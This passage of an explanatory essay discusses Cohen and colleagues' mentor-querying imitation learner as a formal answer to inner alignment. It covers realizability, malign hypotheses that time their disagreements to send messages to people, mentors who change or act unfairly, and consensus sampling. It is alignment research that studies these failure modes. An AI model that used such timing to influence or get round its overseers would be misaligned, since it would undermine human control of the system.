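This answers the Sally example if the learner keeps Ted's knowledge of flowers after Ted loses its place, and makes the combination before a committee of malign hypotheses acts. But a learner can only combine knowledge that some hypothesis already has. None of the invoice agent's spending limits depends on the account number, so no combination of them does either.

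### Classes that contain the mentor and classes a computer can search

Cohen and colleagues suggest two very broad classes, the smaller of which contains only linear-time programs, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the history. In his post, Demski gives a reason to think that even this class would contain a person. He describes humans as essentially linear-time algorithms, because the brain can apply only about the same processing power to each new response.

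Nobody can search such a class, however. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ programs a second would take about 40,000 years to test every program 100 bits long, which is the length of about 12 characters of text. Cohen agreed that the assumption was realistic only in theory, and did not expect anyone to compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain.

If the class contains all programs, it is also impossible to predict when the questions will end, because two programs can agree for an extremely long time before they differ. Demski notes that for programs up to a given length, the best available limit on this time is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The designer therefore can't keep the agent in a safe training environment until it has finished learning. Cohen considered this a minor drawback, since one person could answer questions for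 many copies of the agent.

Practical methods search far less. Demski pointed out that deep learning keeps a single hypothesis and improves it step by step, so a committee of 100 networks takes 100 times as much computing. Cohen replied that any learner has to consider many hypotheses to find a good one, and could keep the runners-up. Demski answered that in a single training run the runners-up would mostly be earlier and worse versions of the same network, so their agreement would mean little.

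Separate training runs may not help much either. Demski estimates that if each run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs would give a high chance that at least one is safe. If the runs are independent, ten give a 65% chance, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. But if there is a 10% chance that the training method always produces safe models and a 90% chance that it never does, no number of runs raises the chance above 10%. Demski thinks the real uncertainty is almost entirely about the method. Language models from different companies share errors, which suggests that even changing the method may not make the runs independent.

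Cohen did not want to train huge numbers of networks. He argued that if step-by-step search is enough to reach general intelligence, it must search a space where very different hypotheses lie close together. Demski granted that one large network might already contain many hypotheses, but asked how anyone would check whether they agree. Cohen accepted that extracting diverse hypotheses from a network might be hard, and said he had reduced the original problem to that one. Another commenter on Demski's post suggested sampling hypotheses from an approximate posterior, which would take only one training run. The sample would still contain only hypotheses the network can represent and the approximation can reach.

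### A mentor who changes

Changing their minds doesn't by itself put people outside the class. Cohen and colleagues let a policy depend on everything that has happened so far. An owner who lowers her spending limit after a bad month follows one fixed policy in this sense, provided the agent's records show that the month was bad.

If the mentor changes for reasons the agent can't observe, an exact hypothesis has to specify when. Suppose she may change her limit once during the next 10,000 invoices, and the class contains a hypothesis for every date and every pair of old and new limits. With ten possible limits, there are 900,000 such hypotheses. Her answers soon show that her current limit is 700 euros, but they can't rule out a change on the next invoice. For every invoice from 100 euros up to 1,000, some remaining hypothesis predicts that she has just changed her limit and would now give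 the opposite answer.

If α is small enough to keep all these hypotheses on the committee, the agent asks about every such invoice until she changes her limit, which may never happen. If α is larger and only the hypothesis that her limit is constant remains, the agent stops asking. When she later lowers her limit to 400 euros, the agent keeps paying invoices for 500 euros. Adding hypotheses about change can make the class realizable, but it prevents questions from becoming rare.

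### A mentor who behaves differently because the agent asked

Demski gave the example of a self-driving car that hands control to a person during an emergency. The person might have avoided the crash if she had been driving all along, but she was sipping a drink when the car asked for help. Cohen answered that the imitator learns what she does when it asks, so if she would crash after taking over at the last moment, the imitator will crash too. He proposed alerting her a few steps earlier, so she is already acting as the driver when she gets control. Demski doubted that this would stop a malign hypothesis from choosing a bad moment.

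The same thing can happen with invoices. An owner who handles every invoice herself notices when a supplier bills her twice for the same job. If the agent pays the first bill and asks her about the second, she may approve it because she never saw the first.

Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases from their strongest results by requiring the mentor to be fair, meaning that her choices don't depend on who chose the earlier actions. The theorem about rare bad events needs this condition because it compares the imitator with a mentor who acts the whole time, while the imitator learns from a mentor who acts only when asked. The limit on questions and the bound on losing the true hypothesis hold without it.

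A mentor can be unfair without reacting to the agent. For example, the moody owner pays either all ten invoices in a group or none, with equal probability. If she paid the last invoice herself, she will almost certainly pay the next one from the same group, but a payment by the imitator is no evidence of her mood.

Suppose the imitator has learned this pattern exactly and no longer asks. It never knows her mood, so it pays each invoice with probability 0.5. About 99.8% of its groups contain both paid and held invoices, which would never happen if she were acting. Yet the true hypothesis is in the top set, and on each invoice the imitator's probabilities equal hers. One question at the start of each group would solve the problem, but the committee agrees that the probability is 0.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

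The environment also has to be fair. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* noted that an action by the user and the same action by the AI are physically different events. For example, a bank might phone the user to confirm any unusual payment she makes herself, but let the agent's payments through. An agent that copied her decisions perfectly would then lose more money than she does.

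### Where the exchange stopped, and later positions

Demski's main worry, from his original post onward, was that a malign hypothesis can choose when the agent asks the mentor, by disagreeing with the other hypotheses, and might use this to influence people. Cohen replied that a wrong prediction removes the hypothesis from the posterior, so it can send only one very short message. A week later, Demski wrote that he was still thinking about the discussion and meant to continue it. They had not settled whether benign hypotheses keep enough weight if none of the hypotheses is true, or how to get a diverse committee from a neural network.

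In another comment on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Vanessa Kosoy argued that some version of the design can control malign hypotheses if the prior is good enough. She treated finding such a prior as a separate problem, which she was making progress on with infra-Bayesianism. She also expected an unavoidable trade-off between safety and capability, and wanted to use the resulting AI only to help design its successor.

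The later safety theorem that Cohen proved with Ebtekar in 2026 doesn't need a hypothesis that exactly matches the mentor, but its prior is uncomputable, so the problem of searching the hypothesis class remains.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) replaces the exact match with a requirement that at least one model be safe. The method compares the probabilities that several models give to possible outputs. With two models, it limits the probability of any set of unsafe outputs to some multiple of the probability that the safer model gives that set. If the models have too little in common, the method may abstain.

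A simple way to get a limit of this form is to give each output the lower of its two probabilities, as the imitator does, and then scale these up to sum to 1. If they sum to 0.2 before scaling, every probability rises fivefold. Unsafe outputs with a one-in-a-million chance under the safer model then have at most a five-in-a-million chance, even if the other model would produce them half the time.

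Kalai's requirement is much easier to meet than realizability, since a model can be wrong about the mentor in many ways and still be safe. But it requires unsafe outputs to be very unlikely under at least one model. If both models would pay an invoice with a changed account number, the lower of the two probabilities is still high.
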